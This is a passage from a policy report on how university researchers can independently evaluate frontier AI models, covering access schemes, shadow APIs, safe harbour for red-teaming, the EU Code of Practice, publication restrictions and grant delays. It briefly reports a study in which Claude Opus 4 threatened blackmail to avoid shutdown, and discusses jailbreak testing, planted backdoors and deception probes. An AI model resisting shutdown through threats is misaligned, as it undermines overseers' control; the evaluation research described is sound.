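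Negative results about methods probably carry over best from open-weight models to closed ones. A group can plant a backdoor in an open-weight model and check whether a detection method finds it. If the method misses it, nobody should rely on that method to clear a closed model. This work has no deadline and needs no pre-release access, and it would help every reviewer who does get that access.

### From access to evidence

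Both sides of the argument about universities tend to overlook the point in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A reviewer can work in the developer's offices and still learn little. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. More access lets reviewers test a model in more settings, but they still have to justify applying the results outside those settings.

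Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, does not show that a model has expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. Outsiders can ask these questions about a review only if they know what the reviewer did. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which says that embedded evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and the nature of their access.

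Suppose a reviewer with AL3 access tests the claim that a model doesn't deceive its users by running a deception probe on 500 conversations, and the probe flags none of them. The result covers only one probe and those 500 conversations, and it means little unless the reviewer knows how often the probe misses real deception. A university group could estimate that rate in advance by training open-weight models to deceive in known ways and counting how many cases the probe catches. It would then need the developer's permission to refit the probe to the closed model and check it again there. But it could ask for a few days of access to run a specific test, and tell the developer beforehand how often that test had missed deception in the open-weight models.

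## Researcher access schemes and legal protection

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run access schemes for academics, but most of these schemes only offer free access to closed models that anyone can pay to use. A group can also pay for an ordinary account and start testing without asking permission, but the account's terms usually forbid many of the prompts that a safety review depends on.

### What the companies offer

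OpenAI has announced three schemes. Its *Researcher Access Program application* describes credits for research on the risks and social effects of AI. Its December 2024 call, *Early access for safety testing*, offered outside researchers access to unreleased models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (July 2026) sets out the terms of the largest scheme, which is for scientists who want to use ChatGPT in their own work. Anthropic and Google mainly give API credits, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* (as of October 2025).

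In every scheme, the company itself chooses who gets access.

| Scheme and purpose | Who may apply | What they get | For how long | When the company selects | Critical testing and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program (studying AI) | Researchers at universities, other research organisations and nonprofits, in countries where OpenAI offers its API | Up to $1,000 in credits for public models | 12 months | Every three months | Red-teaming is a listed topic, but usage policies still apply. OpenAI also has a publication policy. |
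| OpenAI early access call (studying AI) | Safety and security researchers | Unreleased models | Not announced | Once, with applications closing on January 10, 2025 | OpenAI invited tests and demonstrations of dangerous abilities. It announced no publication terms. |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program (studying AI) | Researchers in AI safety and alignment, in countries where Claude is available | $1,000 in credits for public models, rarely more | Not announced | Every month | No exemption from the usage policy. No publication terms announced. |
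| Gemini Academic Program (both) | Faculty, staff and doctoral students in supported countries | Credits and higher rate limits | Until Google withdraws them | Every month | Google welcomes evaluations, including of safety. No publication terms announced. |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (using AI in science) | Researchers at selected universities with a high level of research activity | A free account, and up to four more for colleagues | Through 2027 | Applications opened in July 2026 | No terms announced for testing or publication. |

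Only Google's higher rate limits, which let researchers send queries faster, and the early access call offered anything researchers could not buy. No scheme promises a version with fewer safeguards or gives access to a model's activations. Google advertises token probabilities and fine-tuning for Gemini, so its users get part of what a grey-box reviewer needs.

The early access call came closest to pre-release reviewing. OpenAI asked for new evaluations and controlled demonstrations of how a model could cause serious harm, and it was willing to consider applicants it had not invited by name. But OpenAI said the scheme would not replace its formal safety testing or red-teaming, so a successful applicant had no defined part in the release decision.

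### What $1,000 buys

At $3 per run, the price in the earlier agent test example, $1,000 pays for 333 runs. The standard error on a success rate of 50% would be 2.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. But the group would have a 72% chance of missing misbehaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Princeton's $40,000 leaderboard would have required 40 of these grants.

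Simple questions cost much less. At the same token prices, a 500-token question with a 300-token answer costs less than a cent, so $1,000 covers 125,000 of them. The credits therefore suit multiple-choice tests and short conversations, but reviewers learn least about agents from these kinds of test.

The credits can take months to arrive. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* gives a wait of four to six weeks after each quarterly review, so a group that applies just after the June review may have to wait until October or November. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, reviews them on the first Monday, and does not reply to unsuccessful applicants. A group that needs to start sooner can buy credits in the meantime, but then the scheme only helps groups that already have some money.

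### Free accounts for scientists

ChatGPT for Academic Researchers is far larger. It began with 10,000 places in summer 2026, and OpenAI plans to expand it to 100,000. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the aim is to help researchers make scientific breakthroughs. Applicants must describe their active research and how they plan to use the model in it. The scheme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside scientific research through 2027.

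These accounts add little reviewing capacity. A geneticist who uses GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse sequencing data is a user of the model, even if she notices its mistakes and reports them. A reviewer needs to send thousands of controlled prompts to a known version of the model, which usually requires the API. The accounts do include Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which could help a group write its harness or search its logs.

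### Researchers who buy access elsewhere

OpenAI and Anthropic don't accept applicants from countries where their APIs are unavailable, and some researchers turn to unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied these "shadow APIs", which claim to pass queries on to models such as GPT-5 but don't say how they get access.

The team began with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 that had published their code. Of the 92 projects it found that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses and found 17 services used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers.

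Most of the papers' authors work in places such as China, where the developers restrict access, and resellers also charge less. These numbers are good evidence that company schemes leave a need unmet, though they don't show why each team chose a reseller. Some may have wanted one interface for models from several developers. A larger credit scheme would help researchers who can't afford the official price, but not those in excluded countries.

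The team then tested three of the services, chosen partly for their popularity, and sent the same questions to the official APIs. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the resellers. Under one jailbreak, the model scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a reviewer who relied on a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was.

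The team used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to a standard set of prompts, to find out which models the services were really running. In a trial with known models, the method was right 96% of the time. Of the 24 combinations of service and model the team checked, 11 failed. Two services that claimed to offer GPT-5, for example, gave answers that more closely resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

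Fingerprinting can't catch every problem. The resold Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three services even though its medical score had fallen sharply, and the team could not establish why. Reviewers who want to attribute a result to a named model therefore need the official API. The team measured only three of the 17 services, so the other 14 may be better or worse. Four of the 17 have already closed, which makes the papers that used them harder to reproduce.

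### Testing without permission

A group with an official account still has to follow the developer's usage policy. To check whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a reviewer has to ask it for help with one, and the policy usually prohibits that request. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers can respond by closing the account or taking legal action.

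Suspension is probably the greater risk. Longpre and colleagues, most of them academics, knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had found what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts.

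Researchers who jailbreak a model may face legal risk under two American laws, but how these laws apply to jailbreaks is uncertain. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts attempts to get around technical protections on copyrighted work. Companies and others have used these laws against security researchers. OpenAI has accused the New York Times of hacking because of research the newspaper did on a model for a copyright lawsuit.

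The threat of a lawsuit can affect what academics study, even if a developer never sues. In informal discussions, researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they were unsure what they could publish. Some might choose milder attacks, or test text rather than images, to avoid trouble. This evidence comes from people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone the risk had deterred altogether.

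Anthropic advises programmes with many members to share a single organisation account, and it acts when an organisation's prompts exceed its thresholds for violations. One student's jailbreak tests could therefore endanger access for a whole university group that shares an account. Keeping those tests on a separate account would be safer, if the developer agrees.

### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its models in good faith and follow set rules. Longpre and colleagues propose both a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account bans, because a promise not to sue is of little use to researchers who have lost access to the models.

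For the legal half, the developer would treat good-faith research as authorised and waive the terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued, the developer would support the researcher's claim to have acted in good faith. In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, protect users' data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer could not be the sole judge of good faith, because it might withdraw protection from researchers whose findings it disliked.

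On the technical side, the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended unfairly. It could let trusted outside organisations, such as universities or NAIRR, approve researchers before they start testing. It would also offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended.

One objection is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. This is a weak objection to legal protection, since a court can examine afterwards what someone did with the answers, and a person who used them to attack a hospital would not be protected. It is a stronger objection to exempting researchers from filters, which must block or allow a prompt within seconds, because a researcher's request for malware may look exactly like a criminal's. Approving researchers in advance would solve much of this problem, but somebody has to check the applicants. University ethics committees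 already examine experiments on people, and they could perhaps examine red-teaming plans as well.

A company can promise not to sue researchers, but it cannot protect them from criminal charges. In some countries, generating certain images is illegal whatever the purpose, and only governments can protect researchers from prosecution for it.

### What companies have adopted since

After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security research to cover model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. Suspended researchers can appeal through OpenAI's help centre. These measures partly meet both halves of the proposal, but members of OpenAI's credit scheme must still follow its usage policies.

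At the time, Anthropic's and Meta's protections covered only security research, and each company had the final say on who had acted in good faith. In March 2026, Anthropic still did not exempt members of its credit scheme from its usage policy. People working specifically on jailbreaks could instead apply to the company's bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws. Close collaborators of an Anthropic employee could ask that employee to request an exemption.

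The exemption for collaborators is better than none, but it favours people who already know someone at Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues had warned about this kind of favouritism. The favouritism is also a problem for independent review, because the researchers with the fewest ties to the company are the least likely to get an exemption.

Some of the effort has moved to general rules that any company can adopt. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers against third-party claims. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but its announcement names no company that has adopted the safe harbour and contains no promise about account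 suspensions.

American law has changed less. In 2022, the Department of Justice said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. A study of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for instance, may not count as security research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, point out that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but has not done the same for AI safety researchers.

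### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes further than any of the credit schemes. Its safety chapter is for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that could pose systemic risks, and names weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. The chapter's drafters expected it to apply to about five to fifteen companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

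Companies that sign the code promise to have independent outsiders evaluate a model as part of the full risk assessment before its release. A company can skip this step only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if the company looks early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

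The code's requirements for evaluators suit academics well. The suggested qualifications include a doctorate, recognised publications or a widely used evaluation method. Evaluators also need experience of testing models and knowledge of the risk in question, so a computer scientist testing for biological dangers should probably work with a biologist. Universities are likely to find it harder to meet the requirements for proper information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets.

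The code's definition of "independent" may also exclude some professors, since evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The definition does not specify how much funding counts as dependence. A group that once received $1,000 in credits would hardly count as dependent, but a laboratory that a developer largely funds might.

Qualified evaluators should get suitable access and information, as well as enough computing and engineering support. A university group could then run computationally demanding tests without a computing allocation of its own. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, as an example rather than a fixed minimum. Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts and results without permission, which would help a group keep its test questions secret.

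After a model's release, signatories also have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain of thought if there is one. They have to publish the criteria by which they choose these evaluators.

In the same part of the code, signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" over an evaluator's tests or publications, which provides both a legal and a technical safe harbour. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats, and they must follow the developer's procedure for reporting flaws. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days (about six weeks), which is half the usual period in the 2024 proposal.

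For a university, these are much better terms than $1,000 and an unchanged usage policy. But the developer still writes the criteria and chooses the evaluators, and the code doesn't say how many are "adequate". The protection seems to cover only the evaluators the developer chooses, so a group that tests a model uninvited may be no better protected than before. The code is also optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show compliance with the law in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026, so it is too early to judge how many academics will benefit.

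If several qualified university groups answer a developer's public call, the developer will find it much harder to use the second exception by claiming that it could not appoint anyone. The groups would need to have their security procedures and staff ready before the call opens, because four weeks is too short to arrange them from scratch.

### A right to platform data

EU law already gives researchers a stronger position with social media companies and search engines. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets them request data from the largest of these services. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, notes that access depended on platforms' voluntary schemes before the Act.

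Researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public. For internal data, they apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority in each member state, which decides whether they qualify as "vetted researchers" and then acts as an intermediary between them and the platform. A platform therefore can't choose researchers it likes the way AI developers can.

Article 40 is a useful precedent for a right to test AI models, though it doesn't grant one itself. Under a similar scheme, a national authority could check a university group's independence, security and research plan, and the developer would then have to provide a controlled interface. Groups without contacts at the company would get access on the same terms as groups with them.

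So far, however, the process has been slow. The Commission published the detailed rules for internal data in July 2025, and researchers gained the right to apply when the rules took effect on October 29. Almost seven months later, on May 19, 2026, the Commission met platforms and coordinators to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some of the delay is understandable in a new system involving many national authorities, and later requests may move faster. But developers replace their models so quickly that a similar delay would make a review useless for most decisions about the model.

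Researchers and platforms may also disagree about which studies qualify. Researchers can get data only to study systemic risks or the measures against them. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* describes a growing academic literature about what "systemic risk" means. The problem would be smaller for AI models, because the EU's code already names the main risks.

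A right to test models would work better if the authority vetted groups in advance. It could check a group's independence and security once and approve it for several years. When a new model appeared, the authority would only have to examine the proposed test, and the group could spend most of a 20-day window running it.

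## Publication incentives and confidentiality

A university group that gets access to a model may still have little reason to review it. Many reviews produce nothing new enough for an academic paper, and when one does, the developer may not let the researchers publish it. Universities can do a lot to reward routine reviews, since they decide whom to hire and promote. They have much less control over secrecy, which depends on what developers will accept in a contract.

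### What an academic career rewards

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS, whose reviewers judge a paper's originality and significance as well as its correctness. Hiring committees look at a candidate's papers and at what other professors write about them. To get a permanent post, a professor usually needs outside experts to say that her work has influenced the field. Doctoral students have the least time for routine work, because they must produce a thesis of original research within a few years.

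Researchers get little academic credit for reviewing AI models. If a group runs the same hacking test on six new models in a year, the first run may lead to a paper about the test, but the next five mostly add rows to a table. If the group finds nothing dangerous, conference reviewers will reasonably ask whether the model is safe or the test is weak, and answering them takes a lot of extra work. If the group persuades a developer to delay a release by writing a confidential memo, that may be its most useful work of the year, but hiring committees can't read the memo.

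The same incentives favour alarming results. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the UK's AISI said that many tests of whether models scheme relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and often led to exaggerated interpretations. In one well-known study, Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the user's affair to stop him from shutting it down. Most press coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly to get it. Striking results tempt company researchers as well as academics, but a junior researcher who needs citations has an obvious reason to prefer a study like the blackmail one to a careful report that a model behaved normally.

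Academics can publish evaluations. NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and in 2024 that track accepted about a quarter of submissions, similar to the main conference. *Measuring what Matters* examined 445 benchmarks, which also suggests that new tests are quite publishable. But these outlets mainly reward building new tests, and a release decision usually requires running an existing test on another model.

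Replications have fewer outlets than original research, but some venues are open to them. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research judges papers on whether the evidence supports their claims and whether some readers would be interested, and does not require novelty. A recurring reproducibility challenge invites researchers to repeat published work. It is hard to say how often conferences accept replications, because authors don't usually have to label them. Even an accepted replication probably counts for less with a hiring committee than a new method.

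Repeated tests can lead to a paper once a group has enough results. Stanford's transparency index publishes new company scores in each edition. Princeton's leaderboard grew from nine models to 54, and other researchers then wrote a paper about the accumulated data. A group could run routine tests all year and publish the trend at the end. The developer would still need each result when its model came out, so the group would also have to write short reports that earn little academic credit on their own.

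Universities could give credit for those reports directly. A department could treat a signed, public review as a publication, and could judge a confidential one by asking its recipient what changed because of it. OpenAI named the outside reviewers of its gpt-oss fine-tuning work and published which of their recommendations it had adopted, so such evidence can exist. A promotion committee can assess a record like that without seeing confidential material. However, one department can't change the academic job market by itself, since its doctoral students will apply for jobs at other universities.

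### A trial that newer models overtook

By the time researchers publish a careful study of a model's dangers, newer models may already be out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that resembles building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

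| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26, 2025 | The trial begins, with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 |
| August 7 | GPT-5 becomes available for the last 12 sessions |
| August 18 | Claude Opus 4.1 becomes available for the last five sessions |
| August 22 | The trial ends |
| November 24 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| February 5, 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
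| February 18 | The preprint appears |

The paper came out 180 days after the last session and almost eight months after the first. By then METR had measured a 50% time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this was the highest value METR had recorded. The figure is a good reason not to assume that the models of summer 2025 were still typical, although it does not measure how well the model helps a beginner in a laboratory. METR (2026) had also received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, dated a week before the preprint.

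Neither academic rewards nor journal review can explain the delay. Active Site, which ran the trial, is an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, not a university group, and the paper appeared as a preprint, before peer review. Preprints avoid the wait for slow journals, but they don't shorten a trial or its analysis. Active Site had written its analysis code before it learned who was in which group, so it could perhaps have released the main comparison earlier, as a short note without the later modelling. University groups could do this too, if the journal or conference they hope to publish in accepts work whose results are already public.

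The main comparison showed no benefit from AI. Four of the 77 people with AI access (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to establish that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

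A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users, although Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They also warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk, because an attacker might be more skilled than their participants, practise more, or connect the model to better tools.

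This null result loses value faster than a positive result would have. If mid-2025 models had greatly helped beginners, a decision-maker in February 2026 could have assumed that Opus 4.6 would too, unless its safeguards prevented it. The finding that those models did not help much is far weaker evidence about a stronger model. The trial therefore could not justify releasing Opus 4.6 with weaker protection against biological misuse.

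The trial was still useful to decision-makers. The models did well on biology benchmarks, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. A high benchmark score alone is therefore weak evidence that a beginner can do the work with the model's help. The models did seem to help with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, although this difference could be due to chance. They were poor at choosing DNA fragments and often gave incorrect sequences. A reviewer could test a new model on that step alone and find out in days whether the weakness remains, without repeating an eight-week trial. Such a routine test would be sensible, but academics would get little credit for running it.

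The internet group's results will also stay useful longer than the AI group's, because they don't depend on any model. They give the next trial a realistic baseline completion rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2% with a one-sided 5% test, researchers would need roughly 250 to 280 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

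Hong and colleagues used commercial models and could publish their comparisons in detail. Researchers who test an unreleased model usually have to accept restrictions first. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Under those terms, assessors may use their work in academic publications if the use is not commercial, it reveals no confidential information without advance permission, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing.

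The broad definition of confidential information covers unreleased models and their outputs, everything the assessor produces by using those models, and the terms of the agreement. A model counts as unreleased if OpenAI has not made it public by the assessor's proposed publication date, and each version and snapshot is treated separately.

Suppose a doctoral student tests a checkpoint in March, OpenAI releases a later version in April, and she wants to publish in May. Her March results remain confidential because the public never got that checkpoint. If she repeats the tests on the April version, one of the excerpts exempts those results from confidentiality, though another may still require OpenAI's approval for the paper. She can therefore most easily publish results that any customer could have produced, but she needs permission to publish the comparison between the two versions, which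 might reveal what late training changed.

The duty of confidentiality lasts two years from disclosure, or for as long as the information remains a trade secret. Two years is a large part of a doctorate, and the model will probably be obsolete by then. The excerpts also set no deadline for OpenAI to answer and don't limit its grounds for refusal. They may come from different agreements, so other clauses could fill some of these gaps.

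OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on an assessment's results. It points to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that appeared after such a review. These reports are good evidence that OpenAI approves substantial publications, but they can't show how often it has refused or how many assessors left something out because they expected a refusal. A researcher who signs the agreement has to rely on the company's current practice, because the published clauses allow a much stricter one.

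### The dispute over editorial control

Talks about embedding evaluators in AI companies made publication rights a public issue in autumn 2026. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had still been seeking strict control over publications as recently as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

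Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It did reserve the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

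The terms for METR that Anthropic announced on October 15 were much better than those Reuters had described. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. According to Reuters, it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, in Anthropic's lowest tier, still needs approval to publish, even though it has already published a pilot review. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more rights later. A university group that had never worked with Anthropic would probably start in that tier too.

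Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, also improves on the 2025 excerpts in some respects. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, but it cannot publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is better than silence but doesn't tell readers what the employee said.

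Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A report that describes a weak safeguard in detail could help an attacker, and a report on training methods could help a competitor. But readers may need the same information to judge the risk. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR admitted redactions force the public to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal.

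Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give others a roadmap for going faster. The roadmap argument is serious because METR itself worries that AI development is accelerating. But outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence would have helped a competitor, because only Anthropic and METR have seen it.

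### Why universities refuse publication limits

METR can decide for itself whether to accept terms like these, but a professor often can't, because many universities refuse research contracts that let a sponsor block publication. These universities commonly give the sponsor one to three months to read a draft and ask for changes, but leave the final decision to the researchers. They do this partly to protect academic freedom and partly to protect students, who can't graduate with a thesis that a company keeps confidential.

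American universities also have a legal reason to avoid restrictions on publication. Export-control law restricts the transfer of certain technology to other countries, and it can treat showing that technology to a foreign student on an American campus as an export. The rules exclude the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. This exclusion lets universities run laboratories with many foreign students without checking each result against the control lists.

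The exclusion allows some prepublication review. A sponsor may check a draft for proprietary information it gave the researchers, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. OpenAI's published clauses go further by requiring approval for any publication and treating the assessor's own results as confidential. Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to what the exclusion permits, but the limit is unclear. If METR itself measures an unreleased model's score, lawyers could disagree about whether Anthropic supplied that information.

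A group that loses the exclusion has not necessarily broken the law, but its university has to find out whether the technology is subject to controls and whether any student needs a licence to see it. Much of the material in a methodology review might not need a licence, but a university may decide that one review isn't worth the checking. The exclusion covers only the results of research, so source code or weights that a developer supplies in confidence may need checking even if the group is free to publish everything it finds.

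Professors can get around their university's rules by reviewing as private consultants, which many universities allow for about a day a week. The professor then signs the confidentiality agreement personally, and the work no longer counts as a university review. Students usually can't take part as easily, so this arrangement provides the professor's time but leaves out most of the group. Some universities instead do restricted work in separate laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

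### Publishing some of it, or publishing later

A fixed delay is the easiest restriction for a university to accept. A doctoral student can plan around the six weeks or so that the EU's code of practice normally allows, but not around an approval that may never come. If the delay is the only restriction, the results can also qualify for the American export-control exclusion once the delay ends. A delay works well for a flaw that the developer can fix, but less well for training methods, which may be just as valuable to a competitor six weeks later.

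When some information has to stay secret longer, reviewers can publish the rest and explain what is missing. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its report on GPT-5: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and background about an interim report. He said none of it affected METR's conclusions. Readers still have to take his word for that, but they know roughly what they haven't seen. In its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR also tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had informed a conclusion.

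Another solution is to write two reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first gave each company a private report. The companies then approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public version covering all of them. A university group could use the private version to inform a developer's decision and the public one as its academic paper. Before the work starts, the group and the developer should agree that the developer may remove only its own information and must respond by a set date.

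Academics often need to publish more of their evidence than METR does, because conference reviewers may reject a paper whose data nobody can inspect. Some withholding is still possible. The Oxford and AISI persuasion study reported its methods and results in detail without releasing most of its transcripts. A paper about a new test could describe the method fully, demonstrate it on an open-weight model and only summarize the findings from the closed model. Other researchers could then repeat most of the work.

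### Whether publishing makes academics more credible

Academics' refusal to keep secrets may be one of the main advantages of using them as reviewers. The public learns more from a favourable report when the university group has promised in advance to publish whatever it finds. If the developer can block publication, nobody knows how many unfavourable reports are missing.

Suppose outsiders complete 100 reviews and 20 find a serious problem. If the developer approves all 80 favourable reports but only half of the unfavourable ones, readers see 90 reports, and 11% of them describe a serious problem instead of the true 20%. Even if every published report were accurate, the overall picture would be too reassuring. Reviewers could reduce this bias by registering each review publicly before it begins, as Active Site did with its laboratory trial, so that readers would at least know that ten reports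 were missing.

However, reviewers don't need to belong to a university to have a right to publish. METR (2026) publicly said that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report's use of a small employee survey. METR can also publish much faster than most academics. It finished its assessment of Anthropic's research speed on October 29 and published it a week later. AISI's criticism of scheming tests suggests that academic habits don't protect against exaggeration. A university's report is also no easier to check than METR's if a developer has redacted the same evidence from both.

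The better argument for academics is that many of them can annoy a developer without serious consequences for their work. METR and Redwood acknowledged editing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know "that it comes at a cost."

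A professor with a permanent post who loses access to OpenAI's unreleased models can spend the next year studying open-weight ones. She has less of this freedom if her students need the access to finish their theses or if the developer funds her laboratory. The freedom is greatest when her group studies public models or published documents, because it needs no one's approval. It helps least with confidential reviews of unreleased models, where the public most needs to trust the reviewer.

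## Grant cycles and the cost of staying current

A permanent post pays a professor's own salary, but grants usually pay for her students, engineers and API use. Grants are too slow for reviewing frontier models, at least when they come from public money in the United States. Having to commit to a plan in advance is less of a problem, since researchers choose what to promise in a proposal and can promise to test models that don't exist yet.

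### From an idea to a first result

Suppose an American group wants NSF money to test a frontier model. The professor finds a suitable call for proposals and writes a research plan and budget, which her university checks and submits. Outside experts review the proposal, and NSF staff decide whether to fund it. If they do, the university sets up the award, the group hires someone, and the experiments can begin.

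NSF took an average of 5.87 months from submission to decide on a proposal in fiscal year 2024 and 6.49 months in 2025, according to its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. Its target for 2026 and 2027 is six months.

Successful proposals may take longer than NSF's average. Agarwal (2026), in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, quotes an official at one university who reported a wait of 395 days for proposals selected for awards and 207 days for those under review. Agarwal works for the Association of American Universities, which campaigns for research funding, and a university with shorter waits would have had less reason to complain. But NSF's average includes rejections, so both it and the 395-day figure could be right.

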